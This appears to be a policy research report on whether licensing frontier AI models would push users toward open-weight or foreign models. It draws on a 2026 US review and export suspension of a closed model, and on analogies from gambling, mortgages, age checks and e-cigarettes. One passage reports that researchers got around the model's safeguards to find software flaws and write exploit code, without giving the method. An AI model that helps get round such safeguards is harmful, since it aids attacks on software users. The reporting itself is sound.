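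They argued that malicious developers will ignore a licence requirement, so a government would have to find unlicensed training by monitoring data centres. Monitoring is feasible while a dangerous model needs a huge amount of computation. As the cost of training one falls, the government must monitor smaller and smaller computing users in more and more countries, until there are too many to police. Licensing would therefore give the government "a few years of time" at most.

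Their main example was Falcon, then one of the best open models. Training it took 384 chips 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That comes to about $800,000 at the lowest cloud price they quote and $2.3 million at the highest. They also cite image recognition, where the cost of training to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after eight or nine years. If they fell threefold a year, that would take about four years.

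Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that licensing would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a security flaw in one model could affect thousands of products built on it. This objection holds even if nobody evades the licence.

The usual reply to the first objection is that it concerns a fixed level of ability, while the frontier keeps moving. The newest abilities still require scarce chips and experienced researchers, so a regulator would have only a few companies to watch at any time. Jared Kaplan's disclosures at Anthropic support this, because the experiments that make a final training run cheap are expensive. Chips are scarce even for strong challengers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.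 Moonshot was short of chips for running a model, but a company without enough chips to serve its customers has fewer to spare for training.

*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, treats the long-term gap between open and closed models as mostly a question of economics. According to an Interconnects review of open models, they are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable work.

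This reply is convincing about who gets a new ability first. But even on this account everyone else gets it later, and in 2026 the delay is months, much shorter than the few years that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is too late to keep AI's offensive abilities away from malicious users.

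Falling costs do not make a licence moot, but they limit it to buying time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. A software company can fix a lot of flaws in six months, but that time would help much less against a new virus if a vaccine took two years. Before introducing a licence, a government should know what it would do with the time.

### Developers keep models for internal use

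A licence that covers only release does not apply to a licensed company's internal use. Because that use stays inside the company, customer data would not reveal it.

Developers already have reasons to keep a model to themselves. A strong model can speed up the company's own research, and rivals can't distil a model they can't access. The main limit is money, since an unreleased model brings in no sales and frontier developers have enormous computing bills.

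There is good evidence that developers have better models than the ones they sell. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model was about seven points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the company's capability index. On Epoch AI's version of the index, a gap of eight points corresponded to about four months in early 2026. If the two scales are similar, Anthropic's internal model was three or four months ahead of its public one, about as far as Fable was ahead of Kimi. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

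Anthropic held that model back for reasons other than licensing, so the example shows an opportunity for displacement, not an actual case. A law can remove that opportunity by covering internal use, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

### Developers move abroad

Moving abroad helps a developer avoid a licence most when the licence applies to training, because the developer can train elsewhere. It helps much less when the licence applies to serving domestic users, since the developer still wants those customers. Staff, investors and data centres also make it hard for a large developer to leave, while an open-source project with volunteers in several countries has less to move.

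In *AI regulation* (2025) and a shorter summary, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse this kind of decision as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to foreign companies whose products affect its citizens. A company can also withdraw from the market. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would cost them more or when they expect tougher enforcement.

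Most of the examples Lancieri and colleagues give are withdrawals from a market. Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. None of these developers relocated, and Lancieri and colleagues do not say how many AI developers have done so because of regulation. The closest precedent for relocation may still be TV3, which broadcast to Scandinavia from London.

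The decision is harder to predict because governments compete for AI companies and investment. Lancieri and colleagues expected this to produce "strategic fragmentation", in which each country keeps control of what it considers most important and cooperates only where it clearly benefits. They thought a single global regime unlikely and doubted that companies would adopt the EU's rules worldwide. They interpreted President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States. That example is now out of date. Three bills to block dangerous models were before Congress in December 2026, so a developer seeking lighter rules might look elsewhere.

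Competition between governments can also weaken a licence before any company moves. If a legislature believes that developers will leave, it may exempt them or drop the licence. Canada backed down over streaming contributions after American objections, without Netflix having to relocate. The number of companies that relocate may therefore understate how much this competition matters.

### Developers publish weights to gain an exemption

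An exemption for open-weight models rewards developers for publishing weights, and the United States created a mild version of this incentive in 2026. The administration's voluntary review would exempt open-weight models from American companies, according to two August reports, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* goes further and proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, because Chinese developers have become the default choice for anyone who wants to download a model.

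For most leading developers, publishing their weights to get this exemption would make no sense. Anthropic and OpenAI's main product is access to their models, and publishing the weights to avoid a review would let any host sell the same thing. The exemption would be more tempting to a company that makes its money in another way or cannot serve all its customers. Krywko suggests that publishing K3's weights let Moonshot spread the model far beyond its own computers.

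Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, four months after the reports of the exemption. No public evidence connects the two events, and Amazon had a commercial reason to publish, because it rents out the computers on which other companies run models. No developer is known to have released weights to avoid the review. Developers would be more tempted to do so if a licence were compulsory, and a regulator could not reverse any release that the exemption caused. Lawmakers therefore have a good reason to leave the exemption out of a licensing law without waiting for proof that developers would use it.

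## The United States review of closed models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government reviewed the strongest American closed models but not open-weight models. That difference makes the review a natural place to look for displacement. Chinese open-weight models gained American customers that summer, but they had already been gaining them for months, and the available figures cannot show how much of the later growth came from the government's actions.

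### An order, a suspension and a delayed launch

President Trump's executive order of 2 June told security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were strong enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

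On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

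The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were right, the government had suspended a closed model over something that people could already do with a model it could not control.

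The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it no longer needed an export licence. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

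While Fable was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026), and the government had to approve each customer (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". After more testing, the administration approved a broad launch (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

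### The August framework

On 4 August officials showed AI companies the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. The White House has not published it, so outsiders know its terms only from people who were briefed on it.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers a model if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that neither of the last two conditions is clearly defined. The developer can hand over the model, preferably in a nearly finished version, for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies then review it. In the June order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer if those partners get their own period of early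 access.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it and limits employees' access. Nolan takes these limits to cover the developer's own staff. If that is correct, the framework partly closes the gap for internal use, at least during the review. A developer could still use the model internally for months before submitting it.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. If a closed model and an open-weight model got the same score on the NSA's test, only the closed one would face a review. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

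### Whether this amounts to a licence

From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence in the strict sense, because it could not lawfully let a foreign national use Fable without the government's permission. None of its rivals needed such permission for their models. The GPT-5.6 launch and the August framework are harder to classify, because OpenAI agreed to a request and the framework is formally voluntary.

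*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the whole arrangement is a licence. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but notes that the government set the standard and decided who got early access and when the public could have the model. It adds that the government had just shown what it could do to a company that displeased it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours light regulation, reached much the same conclusion. Nolan quotes him calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

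Others take the word "voluntary" more seriously. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, called the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Fear also may not have been OpenAI's only reason for cooperating. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic. This earlier work does not explain why OpenAI accepted a limited launch, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff was not its preferred approach.

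The export order makes the critics' case stronger than the framework alone would. A developer that refuses a review in 2026 has to consider that the Commerce Department can cut off its foreign customers, and perhaps all its customers, overnight. The review therefore works much like a licence for the few companies with the strongest closed models.

But the review lacks most of what would make a licence predictable. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU AI Act, a published law that specifies when officials can demand information or evaluate a model. Anthropic did not object to the government having power to block a release, but asked for a transparent process set out in statute. The bills in Congress are different attempts to create one.

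### Usage before and after 12 June

If the suspension displaced users, open-weight models should have gained share when Fable became unavailable. The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where users can send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online analysis of its traffic, gives each model developer's weekly share of the tokens users sent. The suspension began on the evening of 12 June, near the end of the second week.

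| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 that month, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The last row makes this doubtful, because the five developers' combined share fell slightly. It should have risen if Anthropic's users had moved to Chinese models in large numbers. Z.ai seems to have taken most of its gain from the other four.

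The size of the fall in Anthropic's share also depends on the starting week. The share fell by 3.1 percentage points from the second week, which included the rush to try Fable, but by only 1.5 points from the first week, before Fable came out. Anthropic's total traffic was higher during the suspension than before Fable came out, at 5.63 trillion tokens in the fourth week compared with about 4.6 trillion in the first.

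These figures give a rough ceiling on the loss. OpenRouter carried about 32 trillion tokens in the fourth week. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, it would have had 6.6 trillion of them, a trillion more than it got. If it had kept 19.1%, it would have had 6.1 trillion, half a trillion more than it got. Even some of that half trillion went to OpenAI, whose share rose from 2.9% to 4.5% between the second and fourth weeks, so those users stayed with closed American models.

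Daily traffic suggests that a new product caused Z.ai's growth. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable, Z.ai's older model GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and the new model soon took over. Graylin and Rosenwasser date GLM-5.2's release to 13 June, but OpenRouter recorded no traffic for it until 16 June.

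The weekly figures also have flaws. They show Z.ai at zero in early June, although GLM-5.1 was in use, so they seem to include only the new model. The eight companies' shares add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks but only 95% in the last. Either smaller developers grew very quickly or the counting method changed, and a change in method alone could produce a two-point shift.

### The longer trend among American companies

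Over a longer period, American companies did move toward Chinese models. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of these companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025. Their share was above 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, four months before the suspension, with a peak of 46%. By July it was roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

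The rise from 46% to 60%, after Fable's suspension and during GPT-5.6's limited preview, is the best sign that the government's actions may have displaced some use. But the two reports may not measure the same thing, since Quartz still gave 46% as the peak in early July, while eWeek cites an estimate of 63% for that month's first week. GLM-5.2 was also spreading quickly then. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who tracks OpenRouter, finds that use of open models jumps with each group of launches and then stays at the higher level, so new models would probably have caused a jump in July even if the government had done nothing.

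Anthropic's own decisions also affected its July figures. When Fable returned, subscribers could use it for only half their weekly allowance, and after 7 July they had to pay for it separately. Anthropic gave the more expensive plans permanent access from 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, says competition from GPT-5.6, and perhaps from Moonshot's new Kimi K3, forced that change. A customer who left Anthropic in the second week of July might have been reacting to the suspension, the new filter, the price or a better offer.

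OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they shop around between models, and its data omit anyone who uses Claude through Anthropic's own app. The payments company Ramp, which tracks business spending, covers more ordinary customers. Among its customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July (Fortune (2026)). The share grew by about a third, but roughly 94% of these businesses still paid for no such platform. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of downloads before and after 12 June, and a download count would not show how much people used the files.

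Open models gained share because their use grew faster, but use of closed models also grew. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly OpenRouter use of the top American laboratories' closed models grew from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens after DeepSeek released R1.

### Why Fable was a weak test

Fable had been on sale for three days when it was suspended, so few companies had built anything on it. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester therefore expected a limited direct loss. Suspending a model that businesses had relied on for a year would probably have driven more of them away.

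Customers could also easily switch to another model from the same company. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied the suspension among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found that many Fable users moved to Opus 4.8. Fable had scored 80.0% on a standard coding test, against 69.2% for Opus. As the study's title suggests, the higher score did not lead to more finished work, so these users had little reason to look elsewhere. A licence that delayed one new model at a time might have similarly small effects if the developer's older models remained on sale.

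Researchers cannot measure the amount of displacement from public traffic data. They would need account records to check whether customers who used Fable before 12 June later spent more on open-weight models than similar customers who had not used it. Anthropic and a payments company could make this comparison together.

### What rivals and customers said

Rivals immediately saw an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser collected several examples and say that none of them was a coincidence. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could download and run, regardless of borders. The Japanese company Sakana offered its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to stay in control.

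The suspension gave Z.ai a better sales pitch for GLM-5.2, but it can hardly have prompted the model's development. Training a frontier model takes more than a few days, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic.

Customers mostly cited cost. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in June that the cryptocurrency company had halved its AI spending by steering employees toward Kimi and GLM models. Airbnb had been using Qwen for customer service since 2025. Fortune (2026) gives both examples, and neither company cited the suspension. An OpenRouter analyst said Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than their leading American counterparts. The saving is smaller on some jobs because GLM-5.2 needs many more tokens than GPT-5.5 to finish a task, but the gap is still large.

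A month of traffic data does not show how foreign governments may respond to the suspension. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open-weight models as a hedge for countries that could lose access to American closed ones. RUSI likewise expects the suspension to push other countries toward open-weight models and national AI projects. A ministry that started planning such a project in June would probably not affect usage figures for a year or more. This slower displacement may be larger than any displacement on OpenRouter, and it would be harder to trace to a single order.

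### Two predictions about the exemption

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI and a critic of the August framework, told Axios that its exemption for open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Nolan reports a similar argument that companies trying to catch up with the leaders would benefit because they would face fewer obstacles.

Nolan also reports the reverse worry among companies that work with open weights, which fear that customers will treat a government review as a mark of quality and choose closed models that have passed one. Some of these companies do not know whether they could submit a model for review. RUSI adds that being close to the US government can itself be a commercial advantage, particularly for winning public contracts.

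Both predictions could come true for different customers. A start-up that pays for billions of tokens a month will probably care more about price than a review. A bank or a defence contractor has to justify its choice of supplier to an auditor, and a review would help. Outside the United States, a review might deter customers because it reminds them that the US government can switch the model off.

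The second prediction depends on customers knowing which models have passed, and a secret framework makes that difficult. The press widely reported GPT-5.6's clearance, but a smaller company might be unable to prove that officials had reviewed its model or to explain what they had checked. The usage figures for June and July came before the framework, so they cannot show which prediction is right.

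### The September accord and the auditors

At the end of September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement. Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October Trump chose four officials to lead an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

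The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each of the six companies must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

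Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had already asked in November who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one when there is no official standard for the audit.

Unlike the August framework, which covers closed models, the accord applies to companies, so it includes Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models. It leaves out every Chinese developer and Amazon, which develops Ergo. A customer who wants a model from a company with no auditor can still download one from Amazon, Moonshot or DeepSeek.

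## Estimating displacement from other partly licensed markets

The 2026 review of closed models produced no usable estimate of how many customers moved because of it. Researchers and regulators have measured similar movements in pornography, mortgages, gambling and e-cigarettes, where some sellers follow strict rules and others escape or ignore them. The most useful number for designing a licence is the diversion ratio, the share of activity leaving licensed providers that reappears at unlicensed ones instead of stopping. If a licence drives away 10 million requests a day and 6 million go to unlicensed models, the diversion ratio is 60%. None of these markets gives the ratio directly, but they give some idea of its size and what increases it.

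### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana began to require websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was pornographic. Other states followed, and *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 with active laws by January 2026. Pornhub, one of the two largest sites, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly all the other states that passed such laws. The other, XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

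Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used this difference to study where people went, using Google Trends data on how often people in each state search for a term. They estimated how searches in the states with a law would have developed without it by using synthetic control, a method that here drew on states with no such law where searches had previously followed a similar path. After a trial run on Louisiana, they registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a striking result later.

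The preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) found that over the three months after an age-verification law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than they would otherwise have been. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, and those for virtual private networks (VPNs) were 23.6% higher. Results were similar across 3,200 variants of the analysis.

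The share of Pornhub's lost visitors who went to XVideos, called the diversion ratio, depends on how big the two sites were to begin with. Google scores each search term from 0 to 100 relative to that term's own busiest week, so a point for one site can represent many more searches than a point for the other, and dividing XVideos's gain by Pornhub's loss doesn't give the ratio. Suppose Pornhub would have had 100 million visits without the law and lost 51 million. If XVideos would also have had 100 million, it gained 48 million, and the diversion ratio was at most 94%. If XVideos would have had 25 million, it gained 12 million, and the ratio was about 24%.

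That calculation leaves out people who moved to smaller sites and people who reached Pornhub by using a VPN to appear to be in another state. A regulator should count the VPN users as displaced because they avoided the age check, even though they stayed with the complying company. Lang and colleagues think that total consumption probably fell.

The biggest limitation is that Google Trends does not show users' ages. The laws were meant to protect children, but the data do not show whether the people who switched were children or adults who disliked uploading identity documents. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with traffic figures, which do not show which departing users were dangerous.

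The rival was free, foreign, nearly identical and easy to reach, much like an open-weight model that a host offers online. But Pornhub closed completely in most of these states, so the closest AI parallel is the June suspension of Fable. A licence that left existing models on sale would probably drive away a much smaller share of users.

### Mortgage lenders that are not banks

Displacement was slower in the American mortgage market. Banks take deposits, so they must follow strict rules, including rules on capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). Shadow banks lend without taking deposits and avoid most of those rules. Most still need state licences to make mortgages, so they resemble AI developers below a licensing threshold more than companies that break the law.

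Shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) asked how much of this growth came from regulation. They studied four changes that increased the burden on banks: higher capital requirements, new treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over mortgages, and the closure of a supervisor, which moved its banks to another one. Each change affected some areas more than others because local banks differed in their exposure. They compared these areas before and after the changes. Banks shrank more where the burden rose more, and shadow banks filled only part of the gap, which suggests a diversion ratio below 100%.

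They then built a model of the whole market to separate the causes of shadow banks' growth. In the model, regulation accounted for about 60% of the growth and technology for about 30%. In an earlier draft, the split was 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*.

The 60% figure is the share of shadow banks' growth that regulation explains, not the share of banks' business that regulation drove away. Suppose, in round numbers close to the real ones, that shadow banks grew from 30% of the market to 50%. Regulation would account for 12 of those 20 percentage points. Banks started with 70% of the market, so they lost about 17% of their business to regulation over eight years. That is still a lot, but a forecast for AI that assumed a 17% loss would be very different from one that assumed 60%.

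The starting date also affects the result. In slides on their study *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues note that the largest shadow banks left the market immediately after the crisis and that the sector's share grew again later, so some of the growth was a recovery. In a later paper, once titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, they modelled how banks and shadow banks respond to each other and found that disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did.

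Among the shadow banks, online lenders attracted borrowers even though they charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers apparently valued the quicker and easier application. AI users might likewise pay more to avoid an identity check or a long wait for a new model.

The same online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that support the market for standard mortgages. The government could therefore have influenced these lenders through those two companies, even though the lenders were outside bank regulation. A commercial host of open-weight models might face similar pressure through the companies it depends on.

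### Gamblers who leave and the money they take

Gambling regulators measure a channelisation rate, the share of a market's activity that takes place with licensed providers. The Netherlands began licensing online casinos and betting sites in October 2021. In the second half of 2025, about 480,000 people a month played only on legal sites, 30,000 only on illegal ones and 20,000 on both, according to *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026), a report by the Dutch gambling regulator, Kansspelautoriteit. That gives a channelisation rate of 91% or 95%, depending on how one counts the people who used both.

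The rate is much lower when measured by the money players lose (their stakes minus their winnings). The newest official figure is about 59% for 2025, up from 54% in 2024 (Evans, 2026, *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*).

The two rates differ because people who gamble illegally lose far more per person. Licensed companies took about €1.2 billion in 2025, or €100 million a month from 500,000 users, which is €200 each. If that was 59% of the market, illegal sites took around €830 million, or €70 million a month from 50,000 users, which is about €1,400 each. A regulator that counted only players would conclude that the licence covered nearly everyone, although two-fifths of the losses were outside its protection.

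These figures are uncertain. The player numbers come from software on the devices of about 6,000 people, of whom only 300 gamble online. If the panel matched the national estimates, fewer than 30 of those 300 would use illegal sites. The regulator estimates illegal revenue from Google searches, and it excluded three sites it suspected of inflating their search numbers. In a 2025 report on the gambling tax, Kansspelautoriteit put the licensed share at 51% for the first four months of the year and expected illegal sites to take €1.2 billion over the whole year. The spring 2026 report put the licensed share at 56% for the first half and 53% for the second. The autumn estimate of 59% for the whole year is higher than the figure for either half.

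The revisions matter because the Netherlands is also a test of stricter rules for licensees. In October 2024 it limited deposits to €300 a month per account for players under 24 and €700 for everyone else, unless players could show they could afford more. The gambling tax then rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in 2025 and to 37.8% in 2026. Licensed online revenue fell sharply after the deposit limits and then stayed fairly stable, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). The regulator and the finance ministry concluded that they could not isolate the effect of the tax because so many rules had changed at about the same time.

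In April, SBC News (2026) reported that the regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, suspects the regulator's own protections may have helped illegal sites. The spring figures supported this concern because the licensed share appeared to be falling. But the autumn figures show the licensed share rising by five points in the first full year of the limits, which is hard to reconcile with a large movement to illegal sites. In a letter to parliament on 29 October, published as 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland* (2026), the Dutch government described the licensed market as stabilising.

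Some gamblers appear to have avoided the limits without leaving the licensed market. The average player used 2.8 legal sites in late 2024 and 3.2 a year later, and Kansspelautoriteit suspects that some opened extra accounts to deposit more. AI users could similarly split a dangerous project between several licensed services, so that each received only a harmless part. In a channelisation rate, both practices would count as licensed use.

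Sweden's official rate is higher, at 84% in 2025, down from 86% in 2023, according to the Swedish gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen (2026). Sweden defines the rate by turnover (Spelinspektionen, 2025), which makes it hard to compare with the Dutch figures for players. The regulator uses player surveys and internet traffic, and the two methods disagree most about casinos. SBC News (2026) reports that the surveys suggest 81% of online casino gambling is licensed, while the traffic data suggest 68%. For sports betting, the figures are 89% and 95%.

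The traffic method shows a large gap between sports betting and casinos, while the surveys show a small one. Survey respondents may not know whether a casino is licensed, or may not want to admit using an unlicensed one. The official rate also excludes platforms that mix gambling with trading and news, although they received 35% of all visits to unlicensed sites in 2025. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide whether to count ordinary software that contains an open-weight model.

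None of these rates measures displacement. Illegal gambling sites existed before licensing, so some of their customers never left a licensed provider. The Swedish Gambling Authority (2025) also points out that not all unlicensed online gambling is illegal in Sweden. For an AI regulator, the rates are most useful as a warning that a few users can account for a large share of the activity that matters.

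### E-cigarettes and the most visible seller

In the United States, companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell e-cigarettes. For years the agency let unauthorised products stay on sale while it decided how to apply the rule. In January 2020 it announced that it would first act against cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. Cartridges fit into a reusable device, and Juul, the best-known brand, sold them. Flavoured disposable e-cigarettes also lacked authorisation, but the FDA did not prioritise them.

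*E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type* (Ali et al., 2023), an analysis of shop sales for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that disposables rose from 24.7% of units sold in January 2020 to 51.8% in December 2022. Most disposables came from China, and the FDA had authorised almost none of them. The tobacco company Altria later estimated that illicit disposables had more than 60% of the market in 2024. Altria has a stake in this estimate because it sells authorised e-cigarettes and wants the government to remove its competitors. But the official sales data leave out online sellers and specialist vape shops, so the true share could well be higher than those data suggest.

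Cartridges lost share mostly because total sales grew, from 15.5 million to 22.7 million units a month over the same period. Multiplying each share by total sales shows that cartridge sales fell only from about 11.7 million to 10.9 million, while disposable sales rose from 3.8 million to 11.8 million. Most of the growth in disposables therefore did not come from a fall in cartridge sales. It may have come from new customers, or from people who would have bought flavoured cartridges if the FDA had not acted against them.

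School surveys better show what happened at the beginning. *E-Cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang et al., 2020) found that the share of American high school students who used e-cigarettes fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 19.6% in 2020. Among those users, the share who mostly used disposables rose from 2.4% to 26.5%. The share of all high school students who mostly used disposables therefore rose by about 4.5 percentage points, while the share who mostly used other devices fell by about 12.4. If every new disposable user had switched from another device, the diversion ratio would be 36%.

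That figure is rough, and the FDA's policy cannot have caused the whole shift. The survey ended in March 2020, weeks after the policy took effect. Juul had already withdrawn its fruit and mint flavours in late 2019, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, and an outbreak of lung injuries had frightened many users. Still, students moved to disposables very quickly. The number of American school students using e-cigarettes nevertheless fell from 5.4 million in 2019 to about 1.6 million in 2024. Unauthorised products' share of sales grew even as fewer young people vaped.

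Enforcement was hardest on companies the FDA could easily find. In June 2022 it ordered Juul to stop selling its products, but a court quickly paused the order, and the agency authorised them in July 2025. Makers of Chinese disposables were harder to punish, so the FDA also targeted shops. In September 2023 it sought fines of about $19,000 each from 22 retailers that sold the popular brand Elf Bar. Two years later the government announced its largest seizure of illegal e-cigarettes, 4.7 million units, which equalled about six days of US e-cigarette sales at the 2022 rate.

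An AI regulator would have fewer places to block unlicensed products than the FDA does, because downloaded models do not pass through ports and shops. But nicotine is addictive, and most AI users would find it easier to do without a particular model.

### What makes displacement worse

| Market | Measure | Result | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography sites, 2023–24 | Searches after age-check laws | Complying site down 51%, rival up 48% | A closed service withdraws and a free rival stays open |
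| US mortgages, 2007–15 | Growth of shadow banks | About 60% due to regulation | Customers move to developers with lighter duties |
| Dutch online gambling, 2025 | Licensed share | 91–95% of players, about 59% of money | A few heavy users leave |
| US e-cigarettes, 2020–22 | Disposables' share of units sold | From 25% to 52% | Enforcement concentrates on well-known companies |

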